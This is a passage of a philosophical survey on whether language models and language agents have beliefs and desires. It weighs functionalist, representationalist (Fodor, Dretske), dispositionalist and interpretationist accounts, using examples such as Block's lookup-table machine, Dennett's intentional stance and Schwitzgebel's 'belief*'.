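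Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it follows more or less directly from Lewis's definition that such agents have beliefs and desires, because their designers made the stored sentences play the roles that common sense assigns to beliefs and desires. They think psychofunctionalists might deny this, because psychofunctionalists would take the roles from a theory of human cognition, and the agents are built very differently from humans. Critics of psychofunctionalism call that kind of denial chauvinism.

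Their argument is strongest for systems with separate files. The sentence about the party is stored separately, like the contents of the first robot's registers, so a programmer could delete it without changing anything else. Even so, the sentence plays the role of a desire only if the language model uses it sensibly when planning, and the party is some evidence that it does. The design of a language model without such files does not include a separate state for each belief or desire, so users cannot infer from the design that anything plays those roles.

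A language model also raises the problem of how much of common sense the definition should include. Lewis holds that mental-state terms "stand or fall together", since a single theory defines them all. That theory includes platitudes about pain, hunger and seeing things. A language model might have good candidates for belief and desire but nothing like hunger, and it is unclear whether it would then fit the theory closely enough for the terms to apply. The definition could instead use only the platitudes about belief and desire. A language model would be more likely to satisfy this smaller theory, but so would much simpler machines, including the charging robot if the theory were small enough.

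### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the unobserved world. Philosophers later used it against Ramsey sentences. If one also replaces "causes" in the robot's theory with a variable, the sentence requires only that there be two things, $x$ and $y$, and some relation $r$, such that the green lamp bears $r$ to $x$, the low-battery signal bears $r$ to $y$, and so on. This is too easy to satisfy, because in logic any list of pairs counts as a relation. For example, $x$ could be the robot's paint, $y$ its left wheel, and $r$ the relation that holds between exactly the pairs the theory calls for. The sentence is then true even of a robot that has no memory and is steered by a person with a remote control, provided it goes to the dock at the right times.

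According to *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a Ramsey sentence requires a theory to be right about what people can observe as well as about how many things there are, though people often mistakenly think it states only the number. This is still a problem for functionalism about the mind, because a definition that required only correct behaviour and enough hidden things would add almost nothing to behaviourism.

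Lewis has a reply, because he never replaces "causes" with a variable. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, the old vocabulary is whatever people understood before the theory was introduced, and he explicitly includes terms such as "because" and "it is a law that". The green lamp does not cause the robot's paint to do anything, so the paint cannot be $x$. Lewis made a similar point about John Winnie's proof that no theory can be true of just one set of things. Winnie let words such as "bigger than" change meaning when applied to unobserved things, and Lewis saw no reason to allow that.

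Others restrict the variables to natural properties, roughly those that mark real similarities between things and figure in laws of nature, so that $x$ cannot stand for just any collection. The philosophers Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi had hoped to avoid this restriction by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution works only if the variables are restricted anyway. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that even restricted variables would not make the Ramsey sentence a plausible account of a theory's structure. This is a bigger problem for philosophers who think science reveals only structure than for Lewis, who uses the sentence to fix what words name and keeps the ordinary meaning of "causes".

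But even when the definition includes the word "causes", a role can be too easy to fill if people may group states however they like. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's example of a bucket of water that functions as a vending machine. The machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents, so it needs three states, for holding nothing, 5 cents and 10 cents. Each coin dropped into the bucket puts the water into a new state, with a new pattern of ripples. If one sorts all these water states into three groups, counts each group as a single state, and attaches a device that hands over a Coke whenever it detects any of the right ripples, the bucket fits the description of the vending machine.

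Schiller's solution is that two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would leave the system's behaviour unchanged. A real vending machine is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, but swapping two of its "5 cents" conditions doesn't change what it does. Swapping two states of the water changes the ripples, and somebody would have to readjust the device that reads them. If the same test applies to the robots, the one with the table has no belief-like state, because swapping B and D would send it to the dock when its battery was full and leave it where it was when the battery was low.

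But this test may be too strict for neural networks. Imagine a third robot that stores two numbers, $p$ and $q$, which both start at 0. When the dock lamp changes from red to green, the robot adds 1 to both numbers, and when it changes back, the robot subtracts 1 from both. When the battery runs low, the robot adds 1 to $p$ and subtracts 1 from $q$, and it reverses both changes when the battery is full. It drives to the dock when $p$ is 2. Neither number plays the belief role, but their sum does, because it is 2 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red, whether or not the battery is low.

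A sum of 2 is also an either-or state, since it covers both $p=1, q=1$ and $p=2, q=0$, and swapping those would disrupt the robot's behaviour just as swapping B and D would. But an engineer could give this robot the belief by adding 1 to both numbers, whether or not it wanted to charge. In the robot with the table, the engineer would have to move the cell from A to B in one case and from C to D in the other. A belief-like state in a language model could well be a combination of many activations. If functionalists ruled out every either-or state, they would rule out that kind of belief too, but if they allowed them all, they would have to accept the robot with the table.

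## The case that belief requires an internal representation

People often explain what somebody did by ascribing beliefs to them. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Fodor and Dretske argued that an explanation like this can be true only if Sydney has an internal representation of beer in the fridge and that representation helps cause her to walk there. If they are right, a state with the right causes and effects is a belief only if it also means the right thing and has those effects because of what it means.

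### The causal argument

Fodor and Dretske disagreed about how states get their content, but both relied on something like this argument:

1. When someone does something because of what they believe and want, the belief and the desire cause the action.
2. They can do so only if they are particular states of that person which cause the action in virtue of their content.
3. Only internal representations are states of this kind.
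4. So nobody acts because of a belief or a desire without having an internal representation of what they believe or want.

The words "in virtue of their content" are needed because something can have a meaning that makes no difference to its effects. Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else or nothing. The content of Sydney's belief does affect what she does, because if she had thought the beer was in the cellar, she would have gone there.

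Dretske used learning to explain the difference. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on, the brain state produced by seeing a monarch makes the jay turn away. Learning connected this state to turning away because the state indicated monarchs, so what the state indicates helps explain why the jay turns away.

Fodor's account is closer to the way a computer works. In Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the central claim is that a person believes that P if and only if there is a mental representation such that:

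- the person stands in the belief relation to it, and
- it means that P.

Believing that P and desiring that P are different relations to representations with the same meaning. Philosophers often picture these relations as a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold copies of the same sentence. Thinking is a series of representations causing one another.

Aydede illustrates thinking with John, who believes that all police officers are corrupt and learns that Smith's brother is a police officer. John concludes that Smith's brother is corrupt, but not that Mary is. Fodor explained this by supposing that beliefs are sentences in an inner "language of thought". A physical process can respond to the form of a sentence much as a lock responds to the shape of a key, and logicians had already found rules that depend only on form and never lead from true sentences to a false one.

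If mental processes respond only to the form of a representation, as a lock responds only to the shape of a key, it is hard to see what meaning contributes. Stephen Stich argued that psychologists need only structured inner states, which might have no content at all. *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* replies that Stich misunderstood what psychologists' theories commit them to. Fodor replied that psychological laws are stated in terms of content, even though the mechanisms behind them depend on form. For example, it is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, even though the mechanism involves genes, not height.

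### Whether beliefs cause actions

In 1963, Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Sydney had also left her phone on top of the fridge. She had two reasons to go there, but she may have gone only for the phone. Davidson thought the difference between having a reason and acting on it had to be causal.

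Many psychologists cite Davidson's argument to support their assumption that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, considers the argument unsound and finds no good evidence for the assumption. Curry argues that recent experiments on how people explain behaviour fit Gilbert Ryle's rival view better. Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, also doubts that ordinary speakers see beliefs as concrete causes inside people's heads.

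These doubts are about what people have in mind when they say "believes". Even if Sydney's friends had no opinion about inner causes, going for the beer would still differ from going for the phone. If she went for the phone, she would have gone even if she had thought the fridge was empty. So her action depended on one belief and not on the other, which is a causal difference in a fairly weak sense. Davidson, an interpretationist, saw no conflict between saying that beliefs cause actions and saying that a person's beliefs are the ones that best make sense of their behaviour. To get from a causal difference to an internal representation, Fodor and Dretske need the claim that each belief is a particular state with its own effects.

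### Explaining without naming the cause

People often explain an event by a disposition that did not directly produce it, as when they say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Around 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a general account of these "program explanations". One of their examples is a sealed flask that cracks because the water inside it is boiling. A particular group of molecules cracked the glass because they happened to hit it hard enough in the right place. But boiling water has so many fast molecules that if those had missed, others would almost certainly have cracked it. The boiling "programs" for the cracking because it ensures that some molecules will crack the glass.

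Sydney's believing that there is beer in the fridge might explain her walk in the same way. It would ensure that some process in her brain took her to the fridge, without itself being a stage in that process. The explanation would then be true and informative even if no single state in her brain meant that there was beer in the fridge.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that explanations that appeal only to dispositions are incomplete. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a person disposed to go to the fridge doesn't go until a mental event triggers that disposition. They accept that conscientiousness can help explain why someone has no credit card debt, but deny that it is part of the mechanism that produces any particular action.

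A dispositionalist could answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask whether that is neural or psychological. Neuroscientists have found no kind of brain state that corresponds to having a given belief, so a neural answer would have to be an enormous list of alternative brain states, and it would be mysterious how such a mixed collection produced such predictable behaviour. If the answer is psychological, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and the dispositionalist who accepts it has accepted the representationalist's view.

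The length of the list is not a problem in itself, because an enormous number of different collisions could also crack the flask. But physicists can explain why nearly all of those collisions would have the same result. A dispositionalist needs a similar explanation of why all the different brain states that might underlie the belief about the beer lead people to the fridge. Representationalists can say that those states all contain a representation with the same content. This is a good argument that human beings have representations, but a weaker argument that the explanation "she thought there was beer in it" would be false without them, since people could explain that a flask cracked because the water in it boiled before they knew about molecules.

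Fodor also cannot easily reject program explanations altogether. If he can say that content belongs in the laws of psychology even though form causes behavior, his opponents can say the same about dispositions.

### The range of thought

*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets out another of Fodor's arguments, which starts from the thoughts people can have. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts in a different order. If thinking is systematic in the same way, thoughts must have parts too. The range of thought is also unlimited. People keep having thoughts nobody has had before, and they can do this if they build thoughts from a limited stock of parts.

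With twenty names and ten verbs like "loves", one can form $20 \times 19 \times 10 = 3{,}800$ thoughts about one person doing something to another. Someone with an inner language needs thirty symbols and a rule for combining them. Someone who acquired a separate disposition for each thought would need 3,800 dispositions, and it would be a coincidence if they had them all.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classifies this argument as an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the competing explanations are. The main competitors are neural networks and representations in other formats, such as maps and images. A map that can show a pond north of a barn can also show a barn north of a pond, even though it contains no sentences. Egan (1991) separates two claims in Fodor's thesis: that attitudes are relations to meaningful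 inner tokens, and that these tokens are structured like sentences. The map challenges only the second claim. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, says that even an instrumentalist could adapt Fodor's arguments for a language of thought, though he does not explain how.

### Evidence from experiments on people

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum prefer evidence from experimental psychology. In one experiment they cite, some people had to sort a deck of cards by making a pile of spades and clubs, and others by making a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but the second group was much slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the form of the belief about the task. Someone who sees a spade and believes the task is to collect spades and clubs can match the two directly, while someone with the negative belief first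 has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that one belief is a disposition to sort quickly and the other a disposition to sort slowly, but this restates the result without explaining it.

In another experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice. This made people quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. If people had merely come to associate the two numbers, the effect would probably have worked in both directions. It worked only in the direction in which the inference is valid, which suggests that the process was sensitive to the structure of the sentence.

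Schwitzgebel's main argument for dispositionalism is that in many cases there is no yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes something. He describes a mother who sincerely says that her son does not smoke marijuana but gets suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. A dispositionalist can say simply that she partly believes he doesn't smoke. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other, so she believes both that he smokes and that he doesn't. David Lewis noticed a similar contradiction in his own beliefs that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On this view, a language model that tells one user that a file is in the main folder and another that it is in the backup folder might also have both beliefs and use one at a time.

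None of this forces a dispositionalist to abandon the view. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel accepts that the human mind uses representations, for instance of shapes in the primary visual cortex, but denies that having a belief consists in having a representation. He can treat the experiments as discoveries about how people come to have their dispositions, just as physicists discovered how electrons produce resistance without discovering that "resistance" meant electrons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the nature of anything science studies depends on what the best explanations posit. Someone who accepts that argument for belief needs to explain why it does not also apply to resistance.

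Their own theory would be hard for an AI system to satisfy. They hold that the laws of human psychology determine which relation to a representation counts as believing. According to these laws, evidence against a belief causes discomfort that people try to relieve, and a belief grows stronger over time if left alone. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so nothing stored in them grows stronger with time. If all these laws were essential to belief, a language model could have excellent representations of the world and still believe nothing. Critics of psychofunctionalism call this kind of conclusion chauvinism.

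### The queen and the rulebook

If an internal representation is just a state that stands for something and has its effects for that reason, it is almost true by definition that only internal representations can cause actions in virtue of their content. Fodor made the more specific claim that a thought requires an explicit representation, which is a distinct symbol or structure in the system with the same content as the thought. A system that acts in accordance with some content without containing such a structure has only a tacit representation of it.

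In the 1970s Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program had told him a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This ascription explained how the rival program played, and it was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained nothing that meant "I should get my queen out early". It explicitly represented many other things, such as positions and possible moves, and its habit with the queen came from the way it processed them.

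Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory covers only thoughts that occur as events in a chain of reasoning. When the program considers a move, it has to represent the position and the move explicitly. Its tendency to bring the queen out is a fact about how it gets from one representation to the next, and a system can follow a rule without representing it.

Fodor had to allow in any case that a system can follow some rules without storing them, because a system that had to store every rule of inference as a sentence would never infer anything. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose a robot has stored the sentences "the dock is free" and "if the dock is free, I can charge". To conclude "I can charge", it has to follow the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". If it can follow only stored rules, it must store this rule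 as another sentence, then store a further rule for applying that sentence, and so on without end.

Turing machines show how a real system avoids the regress. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following rules such as "if the symbol is 1 and you are in state S1, replace it with X and move right". These rules describe how the machine is built, and it does not look them up. Alan Turing showed how to build a universal machine, which reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out. The other machine's rules are then explicit, but the universal machine's own rules are still built into it.

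Fodor's reply protects his theory, but it makes some ascriptions depend on details nobody would think to ask about. One person might have stored the sentence "if it is raining, the streets are wet". Another, without storing that sentence, might be built so that thinking that it is raining leads to thinking that the streets are wet. They would act much alike, but Fodor would ascribe the conditional belief only to the first.

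Ordinary beliefs raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Dennett pointed out that his readers surely already believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although none had ever considered it. Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than eleven, and fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an empirical question. On their view, a person literally believes what they have stored, and can infer the rest when asked. Other things being equal, inferring takes longer than retrieving, so people should agree faster that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their theory will often conflict with the beliefs people ordinarily ascribe.

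For language models, the distinction matters most for the weights, which would have to encode any standing beliefs. It is unclear whether the weights contain anything that means "Canberra is the capital of Australia" or are just arranged so that the right activations appear when someone asks. If they are just arranged this way, the model's standing belief would be tacit, like the chess program's attitude to its queen, and by Fodor's standard only the activations would need to contain an explicit representation.

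### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaving sensibly is not enough for having a mind. A judge exchanges typed messages with it for an hour. Its programmers have already listed every message the judge might send first with a sensible reply to each, then every message the judge might send next with a reply to each of those, and so on. The machine looks up the conversation so far in this list and prints the reply next to it.

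Suppose the judge sends 20 messages of 20 words each, and that at every word there are on average 10 sensible ways to continue. There are then $10^{20}$ possible first messages. The table has one reply to each, so after the second message there are $10^{20} \times 10^{20} = 10^{40}$ possible conversations, and after the twentieth there are

$$(10^{20})^{20} = 10^{400}$$

The table needs a row for each of these, and the rows for shorter conversations add almost nothing to the total. By the judge's fourth message, the table would need as many rows as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly $10^{80}$. If the judge could type any of 10,000 words in any order, the table would need $10^{1600}$ rows.

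Block's imagined machine can tell a judge whether a bridge is open, give reasons, and later refer back to what it said, but it only looks up its replies. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that its replies showed the intelligence of its programmers. If he is right, two systems could respond identically to everything a judge might type even though only one of them believed anything.

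People who judge belief by behaviour can respond in three ways. They can say that nobody could build the machine, so anything that actually passes such a test must work in some other way. This makes behaviour good evidence of belief, but Block was attacking the view that belief is just the capacity to behave in the right way, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute that. They can also ask for more behaviour, such as a second hour of conversation or the ability to cross the bridge, but Block could reply with a larger table that also covers camera images and movements. Or they can accept that the machine has beliefs, and say that nobody should trust their intuitions about an object with $10^{400}$ parts.

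Another option is to require that the behaviour come about in the right way, and to rule out stored replies. Someone who takes this option accepts that what happens inside matters, but not necessarily that belief requires a representation. One problem with the table is that it has no single place to update a fact. If the bridge closes, the programmers have to rewrite a reply in every conversation where the closure could come up, while a person needs to learn only one new fact. An explicit sentence would provide such a place, but so would the sum of two numbers in the third charging robot. Block's machine is therefore a better argument against judging belief by behaviour alone than for Fodor's theory.

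Language models cannot work like Block's machine, because even hundreds of billions of weights are far too few to store a table of whole conversations. A model must instead reuse the same weights across many conversations. This reuse does not show whether the weights include a representation of a bridge.

### Beliefs written in a file

Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, stresses that the hypothesis is meant literally, so that someone who has a belief has a sentence with that content "written" in their head. Language agents may be the clearest examples of systems with such sentences, although theirs are in English and outside the neural network. The agents in Smallville keep theirs in a "memory stream". The language model scores each memory for importance, which helps determine which memories it uses, and adds its own general conclusions and plans to the stream. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini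 suggest that an agent's belief that P is a sentence in this stream with the content that P.

Suppose a programming agent has a note that reads "the configuration file is in the main folder". If someone changes "main" to "backup" and the agent then opens the backup folder, writes commands that use it, and tells users the file is there, the note's content seems to affect what the agent does. If the agent still opens the main folder, the note is not playing the role of a belief. A memory that scores too low to ever reach the language model does not play that role either, though Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could call it a stored belief that the agent fails to access.

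Whether the note is internal depends on which system the belief is ascribed to. The note is part of the agent, which consists of the language model, the files and the program that connects them, but it is outside the network. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum. They argued that the notebook's contents can be among his beliefs. People who reject this for Otto will probably reject it for the programming agent. They can say that the note has no effect until the network processes it, and that the real representation, if there is one, is in the activations this produces.

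Desires are harder to fit into Fodor's picture. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent desires that P if its memory stream contains the sentence "You desire that P". For Fodor, a desire for a party should be the sentence "there is a party" in the desire box. The sentence "You desire that there is a party", stored among the agent's observations, looks more like a belief about what the agent desires. It can still function as a desire, but only because of how the language model uses it.

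Some language models have no files, and agents that keep notes still take many things for granted without writing them down. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how, in these cases, researchers instead look inside the network for representations that could constitute beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations that affect their output, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

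Some philosophers doubt that researchers have found even the representations. They question "representationalist folk mentalism", which combines representationalism about belief and desire with the claim that language models have such states, or at least robust precursors of them. They find the view attractive but think it would be premature to accept it. They argue that neither probes nor experiments that change activations have uncovered representations of the relevant sort in state-of-the-art models.

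## The case that belief requires only a pattern in behaviour

Even if researchers never find internal representations that correspond to beliefs in a language model, people will still be able to predict much of what it does by ascribing beliefs to it. Some philosophers think this predictive success is enough to make the ascriptions true. Dennett gave the best-known argument for this view.

### The intentional stance

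Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can calculate it from the thing's physical make-up, which he called the physical stance. One can take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat it as a rational agent. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he described the intentional stance as a procedure:

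1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had a chance to notice.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a user asks a programming agent to change a setting, and the agent has just listed the contents of the main folder, including the configuration file. The agent ought to believe that the file is there and want to change the setting, so it will probably open the file. The user can predict this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

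Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. One of them listens with a human as Mrs Gardner answers the phone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian could reach the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, and would be amazed that anyone could do it so quickly.

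Dennett imagined Martians who could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he ordered 500 shares, but would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. For Dennett, what those movements have in common is a fact about the world, and beliefs and desires are part of how we describe it.

### Real patterns

Dennett thinks beliefs are abstracta, like centres of gravity. An engineer can work out whether a chair will tip over by treating all its weight as acting at one point, its centre of gravity. Nothing has to be at that point. A hoop's centre of gravity, for example, is in the empty space in the middle. Claims about centres of gravity can still be true, and getting them wrong can have serious consequences. Loading cargo onto a ship's deck raises the ship's centre of gravity, and the ship may capsize if the captain doesn't realise this. On Dennett's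 view, looking for the part of the brain that is a particular belief would be like looking for the part of the hoop that is its centre of gravity.

Abstract objects are easy to invent. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it's no use to anyone. Dennett therefore needed to explain what makes beliefs better than lost sock centres, and he answered that beliefs describe a real pattern.

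Dennett's main example is a grid of dots with 10 rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, so the grid shows five black squares. He printed versions of this grid with different amounts of random error. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can instead describe the squares and list the errors. Identifying each wrong dot takes 10 bits, so the list takes 90 bits, and the whole message is much shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits for the errors. If half are wrong, describing the squares saves nothing.

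Dennett says that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Attributing beliefs meets this standard if it lets someone describe or predict behaviour more briefly than a list of movements would, even if there are many exceptions.

He also discusses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. A simple rule uses the states of a square's eight neighbours to determine its next state. Because one can build a Turing machine out of these squares, a large enough grid could play chess. An observer could predict its next move without error by applying the rule repeatedly to every square. Another observer could work out what a good player would do, which would sometimes give the wrong answer but would take almost no time. The second observer has found a pattern that the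 rule produces, although the rule contains nothing about chess. Similarly, someone could know that a language model only computes the probability of the next token and still miss a pattern in the text it writes.

Dennett called his position a mild kind of realism. He thinks that ascriptions of belief can be true, like statements about the equator, and that they are false where the pattern is absent, however convenient people find them. This differs from calling beliefs useful fictions. A tour guide can usefully say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, although no such man lived there. Because Dennett holds that the pattern really is in the behaviour, he can also explain why ascribing beliefs to an agent helps people predict what it does.

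A short description of a system's behaviour shows only that the behaviour has some pattern. The law $PV = K$ also shortens a list of measurements, but gases do not have beliefs. For Dennett, a pattern counts as one of belief because the short description treats the system as rational. One can accept everything he says about patterns and still think that belief requires more than a pattern of this kind.

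Dennett allows for internal representations. In "True Believers" he says that once the intentional stance works on something, people naturally try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and that only their role in regulating its behaviour could make them representations. For Fodor, Sydney has a belief because she has a representation, whereas for Dennett a state in her brain counts as a representation because it helps make her behave like a believer. Dennett also doesn't require every belief to have its own internal state, as with the chess program that "thought" it should get its queen out early.

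### Superficialism

A theory can also base belief on patterns in behaviour without mentioning interpreters. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defines superficialism about a property as the view that whether something has the property depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe. A superficialist about beauty would say that a person's beauty depends only on the shape and colour of their body. Behaviourists and interpretationists are superficialists about belief. They would have to say that a block of balsa wood believed plaid dungarees were hideous if it could somehow always act exactly like someone who believes this.

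Schwitzgebel's version also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences and to draw inferences. Someone who thinks dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to feel revulsion on seeing them, and to think less of a friend's taste after seeing the friend wear them. Brain states and low-level architecture matter only because they support these dispositions. He compares beliefs to personality traits. People are extraverts because they tend to seek company, whatever in their brains explains that tendency.

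One of Schwitzgebel's arguments appeals to intuitions about cases. In one case, an alien recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, utters words of disgust and would buy a pair only as a joke. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would say that the alien finds the dungarees hideous, however different it is from us inside. He also thinks they would deny this of someone who had a brain like ours but none of these dispositions.

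Most representationalists could agree about the alien, since it might represent dungarees in an unfamiliar format. The case counts only against theories that require beliefs to work as they do in humans. The balsa wood is a better test because it has no internal structure to represent anything, but people may not trust their intuitions about something impossible. Block's machine, which looks up all its replies, raises the same problem for anyone who attributes belief on the basis of behaviour alone.

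Schwitzgebel's second argument is about why people want to know what others believe. Suppose someone has two friends, Trina and Jordan. Trina believes a pair of dungarees is hideous, and Jordan has the same dispositions but a different internal architecture. If "belief" applied only to Trina, people would want a word for what the two share, since knowing it would help them choose a birthday present for either friend. They would use that word far more often than "belief". Schwitzgebel concludes that what Trina and Jordan share is what people meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along. The argument is more convincing as advice about how to use the word than as a claim about what it already means.

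He also rejects Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim that superficialism is unscientific. He thinks that defining belief by the architecture behind it would produce a science of only human or mammalian belief, and that a general theory should not exclude aliens or AI systems because they are built differently.

Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without conscious experience could at most be an in-between case of a believer. For such systems he introduces belief\*, which involves only behavioural dispositions and cognitive dispositions definable in terms of them. Roughly, a language model believes\* that P if:

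- it consistently says that P, or something similar, when asked directly;
- it often says so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, denies something that plainly follows from P, or claims not to know;
- it commonly draws the conclusions that follow from P and its other beliefs\*, when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it gets new evidence against P.

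In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded, correctly, that it was cobalt. He thought that models at the time had beliefs\* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about matters like this. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), attributing beliefs to early language models is not necessarily useful, but highly capable ones behave coherently enough that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them.

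Robots that move around will make it hard to avoid talking about AI systems as having beliefs. Suppose a nursing robot leaves pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. The next day, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. People will naturally say the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects people to eventually drop the asterisk from "belief*", and the meaning of "belief" to change as a result.

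### Interpretationism about language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently) and its tractability (how easy it is to derive those predictions). A good explanation does well enough on all three taken together, and how well is enough may depend on the alternatives.

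Saying that an apple falls because it wants to has no predictive power, because nobody can tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it. A person's desire for coffee, by contrast, predicts that they will buy a cup, that they will not want another after drinking several, and that they may want one again tomorrow. Interpretationists can also say that people sometimes ascribe beliefs wrongly. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, mostly turned its users' statements back into questions. Even if it convinced someone for an hour that it had beliefs, its simple rules would explain its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than beliefs would.

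If a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The complete explanation of these answers involves the training data and billions of weights, and nobody can use it to predict the next answer. It is much easier to explain them by saying that the model believes Lu is a historian of France and has general beliefs about such people. This can work even when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

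Lederman and Mahowald also argue from new names. Suppose a model writes a story about Robespierre in which it calls him "Marion Starlight". That name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training data used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If the model has intentions, its own intention can explain the reference. Otherwise the name must get its reference from people, such as the model's developers, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader, and Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each option. They count this as some evidence that models have attitudes, but it is evidence only for someone who agrees that the name refers.

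They do not specify how well an explanation has to do, and they make no claim about whether models are conscious or intelligent. Their conclusion also depends on interpretationism, which they call attractive but do not try to prove.

In 2025 Lederman and Simon Goldstein defended a view they call objective interpretationism, on which a system really has beliefs and desires if and only if the best account of its behaviour includes them, whether or not it has structured internal representations. Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which he thinks exist if and only if the best geological theory includes them. Nobody says the earth merely behaves as if it had plates, and he thinks it would be just as wrong to say that such a system merely behaves as if it had beliefs.

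The comparison with tectonic plates shows why a theoretical term can name something real, but it does not show that beliefs could be real without representations. A plate is a slab of rock that moves and causes earthquakes. It is what MacCorquodale and Meehl call a hypothetical construct, and geologists could have been wrong about it even if all their observations had matched their predictions. A representationalist could say that beliefs are hypothetical constructs too. Objective interpretationists also have to say what makes one theory of behaviour the best, and whether a theory that mentions a model's internals could be the best one.

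Chalmers avoids these disputes with his notion of quasi-belief. To quasi-believe that P, a system need only behave in a way that can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as believing that P. He thinks quasi-beliefs can still explain some of what beliefs explain. For example, if a model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, it will, other things being equal, give that solution.

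Chalmers's definition leaves open what makes an interpretation scheme appropriate and what a quasi-belief lacks that a belief has. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that the notion requires too little. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, yet it seems to differ from a language model in more than degree. Chalmers could reply that he never meant the term to capture every difference between them.

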